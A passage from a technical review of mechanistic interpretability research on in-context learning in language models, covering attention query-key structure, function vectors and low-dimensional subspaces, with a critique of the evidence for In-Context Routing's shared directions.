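Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, address this by training sparse dictionaries mainly to reproduce a layer's attention weights. For each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, they trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys. Each dictionary describes a vector as a combination of a few features from a set of 2,400.

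That objective alone would allow an arbitrary change of basis, since rotating the reconstructed queries and keys together leaves attention unchanged. Wynrow and Sharkey therefore added two objectives, which require the reconstructed keys to give the right attention with the model's own queries, and the reconstructed queries to do so with the model's own keys. This ties the dictionaries to the basis that the model uses.

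They then looked for the pairs of features that matter. With 2,400 query features, 2,400 key features and 12 heads there are about 69 million possible combinations. After training a mask to remove unnecessary ones, they could still reproduce attention accurately with only 25,000 to 51,000. Most features in the dictionaries also stopped being active during training:

| Layer | Active query features | Active key features |
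|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

Wynrow and Sharkey see this as a sign that attention may use surprisingly few features, though they suspect that imperfect training also contributed. The numbers are small compared with the size of the dictionaries, but far larger than the eight directions In-Context Routing uses per layer. Although the models differ, this suggests that eight directions could cover only a small part of what a layer matches on.

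Some of the features had very general roles. In layer 10, the same pair of features was the most active in two heads that attend to names, although one head makes the name more likely as the next word and the other makes it less likely. Another query feature was active on a large share of tokens and directed several heads to the marker at the start of the text. Attending to this marker is a common way for a head to do almost nothing. A feature like this could easily be among the leading query directions shared by many few-shot tasks without having anything to do with learning from demonstrations.

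Wynrow and Sharkey checked the dictionaries against earlier findings about heads that attend to names in one well-studied task, and the features agreed with those findings. They did not compare tasks. Applying the same dictionaries to several few-shot tasks would show which pairs of features recur, but GPT-2 small is too weak at in-context learning to be a good model for this.

Feature-level attribution applies the same idea to individual attention logits. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kamath and colleagues from 2025 that breaks down query-key interactions using features from sparse autoencoders, dictionaries trained to reconstruct a model's activations. If the residual streams of two tokens are approximately $\sum_m a_mf_m$ and $\sum_n b_ng_n$, where $f_m$ and $g_n$ are feature directions, then

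$$q_i^\top k_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,g_n.$$

In the foo/bar prompt, one feature might represent the test input as a complaint, and another might represent "bar" as the label of a complaint. If the features have strengths of 2 and 3, and $f^\top W_Q^\top W_K g$ is 0.5 for them, the pair adds $2\times3\times0.5 = 3$ to the dot product. This result does not depend on the basis of the queries and keys, because it uses only the merged matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. But it does not explain whatever the features fail to reconstruct.

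Each calculation explains why one token attends to another in a particular prompt, so it does not by itself test whether different tasks reuse the same features. One could test this by listing the pairs of features that direct attention to labels in sentiment, topic and question-type prompts, then removing the pairs that recur and checking whether attention to the labels falls in all three types of prompt. This would detect a shared feature even if that feature explained very little of the variance in queries or keys.

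## Does in-context learning depend on where attention looks or on what it carries?

In-Context Routing assumes that the reusable part of in-context learning lies in query-key matching, which determines where a head attends. The reusable part could instead lie in the values, which supply the information the head carries to the last token.

In the foo/bar prompt, the labels carry different answers, so the attention weights determine which one the model gives. In the prompt "12 → 19, 40 → 47, 5 →", the model has to add 7. If the value at each label encodes "add 7", a head produces the same output whether it divides its attention evenly between the labels or gives 90 per cent to one of them. The head still has to attend to the labels, but only the values distinguish adding 7 from adding 8.

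### Function vectors as sums of demonstrations

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a single prompt forms its function vector, a sum of head outputs that can make the model perform the task in a zero-shot prompt. The study used six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and ten tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb.

To isolate one demonstration's contribution, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the test input. This gave a vector $v_i$ for each of the $n$ demonstrations. They then approximated the function vector of the full prompt by

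$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i,$$

using the same weights $w_i$ for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. Adding the fitted vector to zero-shot prompts also produced most of the accuracy that the actual function vector did.

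Head outputs are sums by construction, but the attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so fixed weights might not have fit well. In one control, Wang and colleagues replaced each prompt's $v_i$ with vectors from other prompts in the batch. The fit got worse, but the cosine similarity was still often between 0.80 and 0.85. Much of what a demonstration contributes is therefore shared by other demonstrations of the same task, as in the addition example.

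### How heads choose between demonstrations

Wang and colleagues mixed in ambiguous demonstrations to make the choice of demonstration matter. For example, "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. They built five such tasks, with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one.

The heads that form the function vector attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations than to the ambiguous ones. They did so even when the researchers blocked all attention between demonstrations, so that each one's representation depended only on its own text. To test whether the keys caused this difference, the researchers kept the last token's query fixed and replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones in other prompts. The difference disappeared, and attention depended mostly on position. Replacing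 the keys of unambiguous demonstrations with ambiguous ones had a similar effect.

The preference for unambiguous demonstrations became stronger when demonstrations could attend to earlier ones. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the share of attention on the three unambiguous ones rose from 32 to 61 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. The effect varied between tasks. Normalised entropy, which is 1 when attention is spread evenly over the demonstrations, fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on the past-tense task, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 on translation into Japanese.

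Wang and colleagues also proved that ignoring ambiguous demonstrations is optimal in a simple model with two possible tasks and one attention head. Each unambiguous demonstration contributes the vector for its task, which is also the best output for the prompt. An ambiguous demonstration contributes a different vector, so any attention to it would move the weighted average away from the best output.

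### Swapping attention and values separately

Communication between demonstrations can improve a function vector in two ways. It can change the queries and keys, and so direct attention to better demonstrations, or it can change the values that the head collects. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues recorded activations with and without communication. In every head, they then swapped the last token's query and the keys it attends to separately from the values, which let them test all four combinations.

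Let $F(a,b)$ be the best zero-shot accuracy that the resulting function vector gives. Here $a=1$ if the queries and keys come from the run with communication and 0 if they do not, and $b$ does the same for the values. The contribution of queries and keys is their average effect over the two settings of the values:

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big].$$

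The contribution of the values, $\phi_V$, has the same form with the roles reversed, and the two contributions add up to the total gain, $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$. In an invented example, accuracy is 40 per cent with neither change, 65 with only the new queries and keys, 45 with only the new values, and 75 with both. Queries and keys then contribute 27.5 points of the 35-point gain, and values contribute 7.5.

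The table counts the settings in which each contribution was at least 5 percentage points. A setting is a combination of task, number of demonstrations and, for the ambiguous tasks, the placement of the unambiguous demonstrations.

| Model | Ordinary tasks (15 settings): queries and keys | Ordinary tasks: values | Ambiguous tasks (30 settings): queries and keys | Ambiguous tasks: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
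| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 6 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 3 | 28 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 4 | 23 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Total | 37 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 146 of 180 | 56 of 180 |

On ambiguous tasks, better matching helped in most settings for every model. On ordinary tasks, neither better matching nor the change in the values contributed as much as 5 points in 48 of the 90 settings. The counts include only gains, so a change in the values that lowered accuracy counts as no contribution. Wang and colleagues report that this sometimes happened.

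This is good causal evidence that query-key matching matters, but it applies only to the gain from communication between demonstrations. In the invented example, the function vector gave 40 per cent accuracy without that gain, and the calculation does not divide those 40 points between attention and values. Each demonstration had already supplied a value that encoded something about the task. The experiment therefore does not show that in-context learning as a whole depends more on matching than on values.

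It also supports In-Context Routing less than it may seem to, because matching helped mainly by choosing between demonstrations, which zero-shot prompts lack.

### What the queries and keys encode

The swaps replaced whole vectors, so they do not show which directions matter. To look for those directions, Wang and colleagues ran a joint PCA on queries and keys from the most important function-vector head in Gemma 2 2B. They used the query at the last token and the most-attended key from each demonstration.

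Without communication between demonstrations, the keys of ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations overlapped in the plot. With communication, they formed separate clusters, and the unambiguous keys moved closer to the queries along the first component. But the function-vector heads attended more to unambiguous demonstrations even without communication, so the difference behind that preference probably lies in smaller components or in other heads. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether different tasks use the same components.

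To test the queries, the researchers took the last token's query from an altered prompt and inserted it into the original one. On most ambiguous tasks, a query from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations shifted attention from the original prompt's unambiguous demonstrations to its ambiguous ones. A query from a prompt with a different test input mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations. In the capitalisation task, however, the test input had more influence on which demonstrations the heads preferred. Ordinary tasks showed no consistent pattern. Naming capitals depended more on the test input, while forming the past tense depended more on the demonstrations.

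A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B gives some support to the idea that queries are reusable. The researchers took queries from prompts whose demonstrations repeated the input, repeated the answer, or mapped the answer back to the input. In many cases, these queries performed within a few points of queries from the correct task, so a query may only need to indicate the general kind of material in the prompt. However, these demonstrations used the same words as the original task, so the result does not show that a sentiment query would work in a prompt about capitals.

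### Two towers

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context* treats a head's query and key matrices as two towers that together measure how similar each demonstration is to the test input. The more similar the demonstration, the more its label contributes to the answer. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, attention instead gives more weight to demonstrations that reveal the task, whether or not they resemble the test input.

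The two accounts are compatible because the tasks differ. With the labels "foo" and "bar", each value carries one possible answer, so the head has to attend to a demonstration of the right class. In the past-tense task, the values carry information about what to do, so any unambiguous demonstration can help, whatever its verb.

The evidence for the two towers comes from Llama 7B and GPT-J on five sentence-classification datasets with "foo" and "bar" as labels. In each model, six heads promote "foo" and six promote "bar". Switching off the six heads that promote the correct label lowered average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent, while switching off the other six raised it to about 99 per cent. The same heads are thus used across all five datasets, which cover finance, news, product reviews, hate speech and film reviews.

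To separate the effect of attention from that of values, the researchers exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout each prompt. They then measured how strongly the value at each label favoured one answer, before and after weighting it by attention. Two models, two groups of heads and two labels gave eight comparisons. Attention changed in the same direction as the weighted contribution in all eight, while the values alone changed in the opposite direction in seven. In these heads, changes in attention therefore explain the change of answer better than changes in the values do.

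However, exchanging the labels also moved "foo" from the last two demonstrations to the first two, and both models favour recent demonstrations. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the order of the demonstrations but kept each sentence with its original label. Attention to "foo" again fell in the heads that promote it. The first result may therefore be due partly to position and only partly to matching between the test input and the demonstrations.

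### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

Demonstrations help partly by showing the set of possible answers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) calls identifying this set task recognition and separates it from task learning, which is working out which inputs go with which labels. In the foo/bar prompt, task recognition limits the answer to "foo" or "bar", and task learning determines which one.

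They look for heads that do each job by comparing head outputs with the label vectors that the model uses to score the labels as possible next tokens. If $a$ is a head's output at the last token and $P$ is the projection onto the span of the label vectors, the recognition score is $\lVert Pa\rVert$. For the learning score, let $u_+$ be the vector of the correct label and $u_-$ that of an incorrect one. The score is

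$$\frac{\text{average over incorrect labels of } a^\top(u_+-u_-)}{\lVert Pa\rVert}.$$

A head with a high recognition score makes the labels stand out from other words, while one with a high learning score mainly favours the correct label over the other labels.

Yang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 3 8B with seven classification datasets by removing the top 3 per cent of heads of each kind, or about 31 of 1,024. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, but most answers were still valid labels.

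Recognition heads overlapped much more between datasets than learning heads did. Adding the outputs of recognition heads to zero-shot prompts restored few-shot accuracy. Learning heads worked better for writing positive or negative reviews, where the answer does not come from a short list.

In these experiments, recognising the possible answers is therefore the most reusable part of in-context learning. This fits the suspicion that In-Context Routing gains much of its accuracy from shared answer formats. But the two scores do not settle whether the shared part is where attention looks or what it carries, because both are computed from head outputs, which combine attention weights and values.

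The recognition heads may not be fully general either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. They attribute this to the change in the label set. If they are right, some of these heads depend on the particular labels, even though the top heads overlap between datasets.

### Addition in three heads

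The clearest evidence for shared content comes from tasks in which the model must add a constant $k$ to a number. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025), Hu, Yin and colleagues used values of $k$ from 1 to 30, with five demonstrations in each prompt. All 30 tasks have the same kind of input, so the model cannot infer $k$ from the test input alone.

They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to make a good function vector from as few heads as possible, which left 33 heads. They then replaced the output of 30 of these heads with its average over all values of $k$, which removes information about $k$ but keeps what the tasks have in common. With only three heads still carrying information about $k$, the function vector gave 79 per cent accuracy on zero-shot prompts, compared with 87 per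 cent for ordinary few-shot prompts. The other 30 heads may mainly supply the format of the answer, such as being a number.

In each of the three heads, six PCA directions explained 97 per cent of the variance in the 30 average outputs. Projecting the outputs onto these directions lowered accuracy only from 79 to 76 per cent. Four of the six dimensions encode the last digit of $k$ through waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The other two encode its rough size through waves with periods of 25 and 50.

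A six-dimensional space has at most six independent directions, so the thirty tasks must share them. The tasks differ in their coordinates along these directions, as places differ in latitude and longitude.

The three heads also matter in ordinary few-shot prompts. Replacing their outputs with averages over $k$ lowered accuracy from 87 to 43 per cent. Doing the same to three heads chosen at random from the other 30 left accuracy at 86 per cent or more in 95 per cent of cases.

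To see where the information comes from, Hu and colleagues wrote the projected head output as a sum over earlier tokens. If $R$ projects onto a head's six dimensions, the contribution of token $t$ is

$$A_t\,R\,W_OW_V z_t,$$

where $A_t$ is its attention weight and $z_t$ is its residual stream. Both the attention weight and the size of the vector it multiplies were greatest at the demonstrations' answers. In a prompt with inconsistent demonstrations, each answer contributed the difference from its own input. After "12 → 19, 40 → 43", for example, the first answer would contribute "add 7" and the second "add 3".

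When all demonstrations add the same number $k$, the head can attend to the answers in the same way whatever $k$ is, because the values carry the information that distinguishes the tasks. Directions in queries and keys could help the head find the answers, but they would not be enough to determine which number to add. In foo/bar classification, by contrast, the choice between labels depends on attention.

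The result is weaker outside the Llama family. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best three heads gave 29 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for few-shot prompts. Hu and colleagues also chose their heads using 25 values of $k$ and tested them on the other five, where the weighted function vector reached 87 per cent. This shows that the heads also work for values of $k$ that weren't used to choose them, but neither the heads nor their six dimensions were tested on tasks other than addition.

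### A concept subspace in the residual stream

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for low-dimensional structure in the residual stream after attention heads add their outputs to it. They prompted Llama 3 8B with 12 demonstrations of one of 34 factual relations, such as a country's capital. At layer 30 of 32, they computed the covariance between the last token's residual stream and a matrix representing the target answers. The leading directions that account for 98 per cent of this covariance formed a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

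To test this, they ran the same test input first with correct demonstrations and then with corrupted ones, such as ones with shuffled labels. They then copied part of the residual stream from the first run into the second.

| Part copied from the correct run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| 73-dimensional concept subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 65.5% |

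The model scored 66.0 per cent with correct demonstrations, so the concept subspace recovered $20.5/26 = 78.8$ per cent of the gap. The other dimensions, though far more numerous, recovered none of it. In Qwen2.5 7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7 per cent.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues tried to make the model answer according to a different relation. Copying the concept subspace worked in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent without any intervention. Copying a random subspace of the same size worked in 2.3 per cent, and copying one extracted from an unrelated task worked in 3.3 per cent. Compact directions that work well within one set of tasks can therefore fail on another.

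It is less clear that these directions represent the task. A matrix that recorded only which of the 34 relations applied would have a rank of at most 34, so it could not produce 73 directions. The subspace must also reflect differences between individual answers. Since both runs contain the same test input, the copied component may include the answer, which the model has probably computed by layer 30. The subspace from another task could then have failed only because its answers were different.

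Another measurement suggests that the subspace does contain information about the relation. Tang and colleagues subtracted the zero-shot state from the few-shot state and projected the difference onto the subspace. The projections clustered by relation (silhouette score 0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1) but not by prompt format (−0.01). A stronger test would copy the component from a run with a different test input, so that it could not carry over the correct answer along with the task.

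The dimensions outside the concept subspace also carry useful information. Tang and colleagues took the change that demonstrations cause in those dimensions and added it to zero-shot prompts. Accuracy was 39 per cent with one demonstration and 58 per cent with twelve. The corresponding change in the concept subspace gave 51 and about 66 per cent.

### Other structure in the residual stream

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied a task in which the model names an object from its description. In Llama 3.1 70B, the main directions of the last token's residual stream change quickly over roughly the first 40 layers and then stabilize. The researchers used a method related to PCA to find a subspace that the middle and late layers share, and chose its size with a statistical test on shuffled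 data.

In their causal experiments, they copy, remove or isolate this subspace, using random subspaces of the same size as controls. They conclude that the model depends on the subspace for its predictions. The number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance rose sharply in the middle layers, so this dependence does not imply that the model uses only a few dimensions.

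Xu and colleagues call the subspace shared because several layers use it, not because several tasks do. They also compared different sets of demonstrations for the same task. As the number of demonstrations grew to 24, both the subspace's directions and the relations between objects in it became more similar across sets. But before transferring a change from one set to another, they fit a rotation between the two subspaces, which a method with fixed directions, such as In-Context Routing, doesn't do.

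Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, argue that demonstrations help by removing information. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the user wants "Male", because the residual stream contains many facts that could serve as a label. To test this idea, they inserted a trained low-rank filter into the residual stream of zero-shot prompts:

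$$h \mapsto hW_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}.$$

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, a rank-two filter was enough to raise accuracy on movie-review sentiment substantially from near zero. When ordinary few-shot prompts contained more demonstrations, more of the variance in later layers also fell within the directions that a filter of rank at most eight preserves.

Besides removing information, the filter can write its output in new directions through $W_{\text{dec}}$. Cho and colleagues showed this by changing the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B". Retraining only $W_{\text{dec}}$ gave 84 per cent accuracy, while retraining only $W_{\text{enc}}$ gave 0. The first half of the filter, $W_{\text{enc}}$, can therefore be reused when the labels for a task change, but $W_{\text{dec}}$ has to be retrained to produce the new labels.

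When no demonstration in the prompt has the correct label, few-shot accuracy falls but remains well above the zero-shot level. This is Cho and colleagues' strongest evidence against an explanation based only on copying labels, because no head can copy the correct label from such a prompt. They also identified "denoising heads", largely separate from induction heads, that help remove information. Switching these heads off reduced accuracy on these prompts almost to zero. Attention to the demonstrations may still guide this process, but the answer has to come from elsewhere in the model.

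### What do tasks share?

The table compares the four studies of compact structure.

| Task | Site | Dimensions | Intervention | Control | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Three head outputs | 6 per head | Add projected outputs to zero-shot prompts | Random sets of three other heads, in few-shot prompts | Heads work for new values of $k$ |
| Factual relations | Residual stream, layer 30 | 73 | Copy from a run with correct demonstrations | Remaining dimensions, random subspace, another task's subspace | Subspace from an unrelated task fails |
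| Naming objects | Residual stream, middle and late layers | Chosen by a statistical test | Copy, remove or isolate the subspace | Random subspaces | Similar structure with other demonstrations |
| Movie-review sentiment | Residual stream, one layer | 2 | Train a filter for zero-shot prompts | Unfiltered model | New labels after retraining half the filter |

The best evidence for sharing across different tasks is that they use some of the same heads. Recognition heads overlap across seven datasets, and the same twelve heads handle five datasets with "foo" and "bar" labels. The tasks may still use different directions within those heads, because a 128-dimensional head has room for many different comparisons.

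The evidence for shared content is strong only within a family of tasks. Addition tasks use the same six dimensions in each head and differ in their coordinates, but none of these studies found content directions that also work for an unrelated task.

Several tasks follow similar matching rules, such as attending to labels and preferring informative demonstrations. Wang and colleagues show that queries and keys cause part of this behaviour, but similar rules could use different directions in each task. To test this, one could extract the few directions that distinguish unambiguous from ambiguous keys in past-tense prompts, then repeat their swap in Chinese prompts with only those components. If attention moved to the unambiguous demonstrations and the function vector improved, the two tasks would share directions in query-key matching as well as a general rule.

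## Are the directions mechanistic explanations?

Directions that many tasks share do not necessarily explain in-context learning (ICL). A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the model that produce a behaviour and shows what each part does. Li and colleagues claim something close to such an explanation when they write that In-Context Routing "internalizes generalizable ICL patterns".

### What would count as an explanation?

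In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of science Carl Craver proposes a two-way test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism: changing the part should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change the part. For the Principal ICL Directions (PIDs), the first half of the test is to remove them from the queries and keys on few-shot prompts and see whether accuracy falls. The second half is to add demonstrations to zero-shot prompts and see whether the queries and keys move along the PIDs.

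Interpretability researchers use a related idea called causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. The explanation is a causal model with a few variables. For the foo/bar task, one variable could be the class of the test input. If we change it from "complaint" to "pleasant remark", the causal model's answer changes from "bar" to "foo". The explanation is accurate if the corresponding change to the network's activations also changes the network's answer to "foo".

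The converse does not hold automatically. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that a change to a subspace can have exactly the intended effect even if the network does not use that subspace to represent the variable. An explanation therefore needs several kinds of evidence:

| Requirement | Meaning for the PIDs | Evidence from Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Separate samples of prompts give the same directions | Accuracy with different source tasks, but no comparison of the directions |
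| Necessity | Removing the directions lowers few-shot accuracy | None |
| Restoration | Putting them back repairs the damage | None |
| Selectivity | Removal harms in-context learning more than other abilities | None |
| Role | Each direction has a describable function | Patterns in the router's outputs and a list of tokens |
| Prediction | The explanation makes correct predictions about new data | Higher accuracy than zero-shot prompts on seven new datasets |

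The accuracy on new datasets is useful evidence, but different mechanisms can produce similar accuracy. Woo and colleagues came close to few-shot accuracy on the same datasets without editing any attention logits. We cannot determine from accuracy alone which of the two methods, if either, resembles what demonstrations do.

Paper Notes' *In-Context Routing (ICR)*, a summary of the 2026 version, treats one result on CREAK as proof that the method captures how in-context learning works. With Llama 2 7B, In-Context Routing scored 56.4 per cent on this dataset, few-shot prompts scored 50.8 and the zero-shot prompt scored 51.8. The few-shot demonstrations, which came from other datasets, therefore did not help, and a faithful imitation of in-context learning would not have helped either. The improvement is useful in practice, but it suggests that the method does something other than imitate in-context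 learning.

### Hub layers, recurring heads and clusters

Li and colleagues base most of their case on the weights and gates that the trained router sets. They first score each layer on each input. They average the gates of the layer's heads and, separately, the weights of its eight directions. They then rescale each set of averages so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, multiply the two numbers for each layer, and divide by the sum of these products over all layers. Layers 23 and 26 are dominant "hubs" on datasets of every kind, and related datasets, such as SST-5 and MR, have nearly parallel score profiles across layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the router has found structural anchors that tasks share.

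This rescaling can make a layer look like a hub because of tiny differences. Suppose three layers have average gates of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and average weights of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. Both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling, so the products are 0, 0.25 and 1. The third layer then gets 80 per cent of the total importance, although the router gives all three layers almost the same gates and weights.

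The training objective may also influence where the hubs appear. Li and colleagues increase the penalty on weights with depth, by a factor of up to 3, so that later layers use fewer directions. They find hubs in the early and middle steered layers but no clear ones towards the end. A router could learn this pattern from the penalty even if the last layers were just as important for in-context learning.

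Li and colleagues find the head with the highest average gate in each layer and compare it across six datasets. In some layers all six datasets agree, for example on head 26 in layer 22 and head 21 in layer 23, but in layer 28 they split between three heads. Agreement on one of 32 heads would be very unlikely if the six choices were independent, but the same router network makes all of them, and a constant term in its final layer can raise the same head's gate for every input. A high gate also shows only that the router lets more of the correction through at that head, not that the head contributes to in-context learning. Switching off head 26 in layer 22 during few-shot prompts would be a simple check.

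The analysis of the directions has a more basic problem. For each dataset, Li and colleagues multiply each direction's absolute weight by the layer's average gate, then average across layers to get eight numbers, one for each rank from first to eighth. The clusters of classification and reasoning datasets mentioned earlier come from rank correlations between these lists.

However, each layer has its own PCA, so the third direction in layer 23 has no particular connection with the third direction in layer 26. The eight averages across layers therefore don't measure the importance of eight directions. Eight items are also few for a rank correlation, which has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{7} = 0.38$ when the two rankings are unrelated. Comparing all 88 directions, eight in each of the 11 steered layers, would avoid both problems. The comparison should also keep the signs of the weights,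 since two tasks that push attention in opposite directions look alike if only absolute weights are used.

None of these measures accounts for the length of the queries' and keys' projections onto a direction. A direction with a large weight may barely change attention if those projections are tiny. Repeating the analyses on an untrained router and on one trained with random directions would show how much of the pattern comes from the PIDs. The patterns would still describe the router, which isn't used in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

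### The fifty tokens

Li and colleagues also looked for words that In-Context Routing makes more probable on every dataset. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the average change in its log probability as the next token, compared with the unsteered model. They then ranked the tokens by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}+\epsilon}\times\text{share of datasets with a rise}\times\log(1+\text{Borda score}),$$

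where the mean and standard deviation are taken across datasets, and the Borda score combines the token's ranks on all of them. All of the top 50 tokens became more probable on every dataset. Li and colleagues call them "ICLness" tokens and associate them with reasoning and explanation, pointing to words such as "illustrated", "connections", "signs" and "capture".

The top of the list doesn't look like a set of reasoning words. It begins "dep", "court", "forme", "illustrated", "constitution", "protected", "network", "thoughts", "colonial" and "drie". Further down, it includes "acres", "pipe", "bird" and "happy", and French and German words such as "leur" and "blieb". "Signs" is 32nd and "capture" 46th. Anyone who expects reasoning words can find several in a list this varied, so the interpretation needs a blind comparison. For example, readers could try to tell the list apart from one made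 with random directions.

The score depends more on how consistent a token's rise is across datasets than on how large it is. "Illustrated" ranks fourth because its rise of 0.21 hardly varies between datasets. Its Borda score is only 0.54, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1, so nearly half of all tokens must typically rise by more. The top token, "dep", has a Borda score of 0.83, so about 5,600 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would typically rank above it.

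Such widespread rises suggest a side effect of the softmax. Suppose a token has a probability of 60 per cent before steering, and steering lowers only that token's logit until its probability is 20 per cent. The other tokens' combined probability rises from 40 to 80 per cent, so each one doubles in probability and gains $\ln 2 = 0.69$ in log probability. Seven of the first ten tokens on the list rose by 0.71 to 0.76. A common shift of this kind could explain much of their rise, even if the words have no connection to in-context learning. Subtracting each dataset's median change across the vocabulary would remove this shift.

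The rises cannot affect the accuracy results either, because Li and colleagues compare only the logits of the permitted answers. If those answers are "positive" and "negative", a rise in the probability of "court" doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Principal components can have a clearer connection with words. Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings* that a few layers store the mapping from inputs to labels in principal components that capture interpretable, task-related words. Words that vary with the task are easier to connect with a mapping than words that rise by the same amount everywhere. But such words also suggest that these components hold task-specific content, whereas the PIDs are supposed to be general.

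### The missing removal experiment

Li and colleagues (2025) never test a model on a real few-shot prompt with the PIDs removed. Their comparison with random directions tested only steering, so it doesn't show whether a model needs the PIDs when its prompt contains demonstrations.

The abstract of the conference version, *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*, describes the method and its accuracy on twelve datasets but mentions no removal experiment. Paper Notes does not mention one either, though a summary could easily omit it. There is no known evidence yet that the PIDs are necessary for in-context learning.

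### When a simplified model stops matching

If a model still gave the right answers after a removal experiment left it only a few query and key directions, this would be good evidence about the prompts in the experiment, but perhaps not about others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of simplification in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

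They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model had to predict closing brackets, such as the last one in "{[]()}", and the test used only those whose matching opening bracket came at least ten positions earlier. Each model had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

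Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences and computed the leading singular vectors of both together. They then projected all queries and keys onto the first few of these directions before the model computed attention. With only four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. With eight directions, it still made errors on some new sequences that the original handled correctly.

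Suppose, for example, that one query coordinate is 2 or −2 in 1 per cent of the training prompts and 0 in the rest. Its variance is $0.01\times4 = 0.04$, so PCA will probably discard it. Discarding it can change at most 1 per cent of the training predictions, but if half the prompts in a new task use the coordinate, the simplified model could be wrong on all of those prompts.

Simplification can also lead researchers to overestimate how well a model generalises. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention weights with a weight of 1 on the token with the highest logit. On sequences with deeper nesting than any in training, the original model got about 75 per cent right, and the simplified model did slightly better.

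The results were similar for larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on other programming languages. The gap was wider for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, such as matching brackets, than for predictions supported by many nearby clues. If the same holds for in-context learning, a few directions might look sufficient for movie reviews with ordinary labels but fail on the foo/bar task, where attention has to find a label from the right class.

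The PIDs are less well supported as an explanation than Friedman and colleagues' four directions, which reproduced their model's behaviour almost perfectly on familiar data. Nobody has reported how well Llama 2 7B performs on few-shot prompts when its queries and keys keep only their components along the PIDs.

### Dormant pathways

Changing a subspace can also produce the right answer through a route the model does not normally use. The three-number network near the start is a simple example. Its state was $(x, 0, x)$, and editing it along the direction halfway between the first two coordinate axes controlled the output.

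*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls the first number a disconnected direction, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second number is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but never varies. A direction that combines the two seems both to vary with the input and to affect the output. Feed-forward layers allow many such combinations because their hidden activations have more dimensions than the residual stream they write to, which leaves many directions disconnected.

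The paper's main example is a task in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in a feed-forward layer to have a chosen effect, and the resulting direction seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it lowered the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits, by 46.7 per cent. But patching the layer's entire activation raised the preference by 8 per cent, as *Whose Effect Is It?* notes. It is hard to see how the layer could normally carry the information if replacing everything in it has so little effect.

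The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. The researchers show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to making a small edit to the layer's weights. This edit can change a fact the model states, such as a landmark's location, by opening a dormant pathway. That would explain an earlier finding that editing works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

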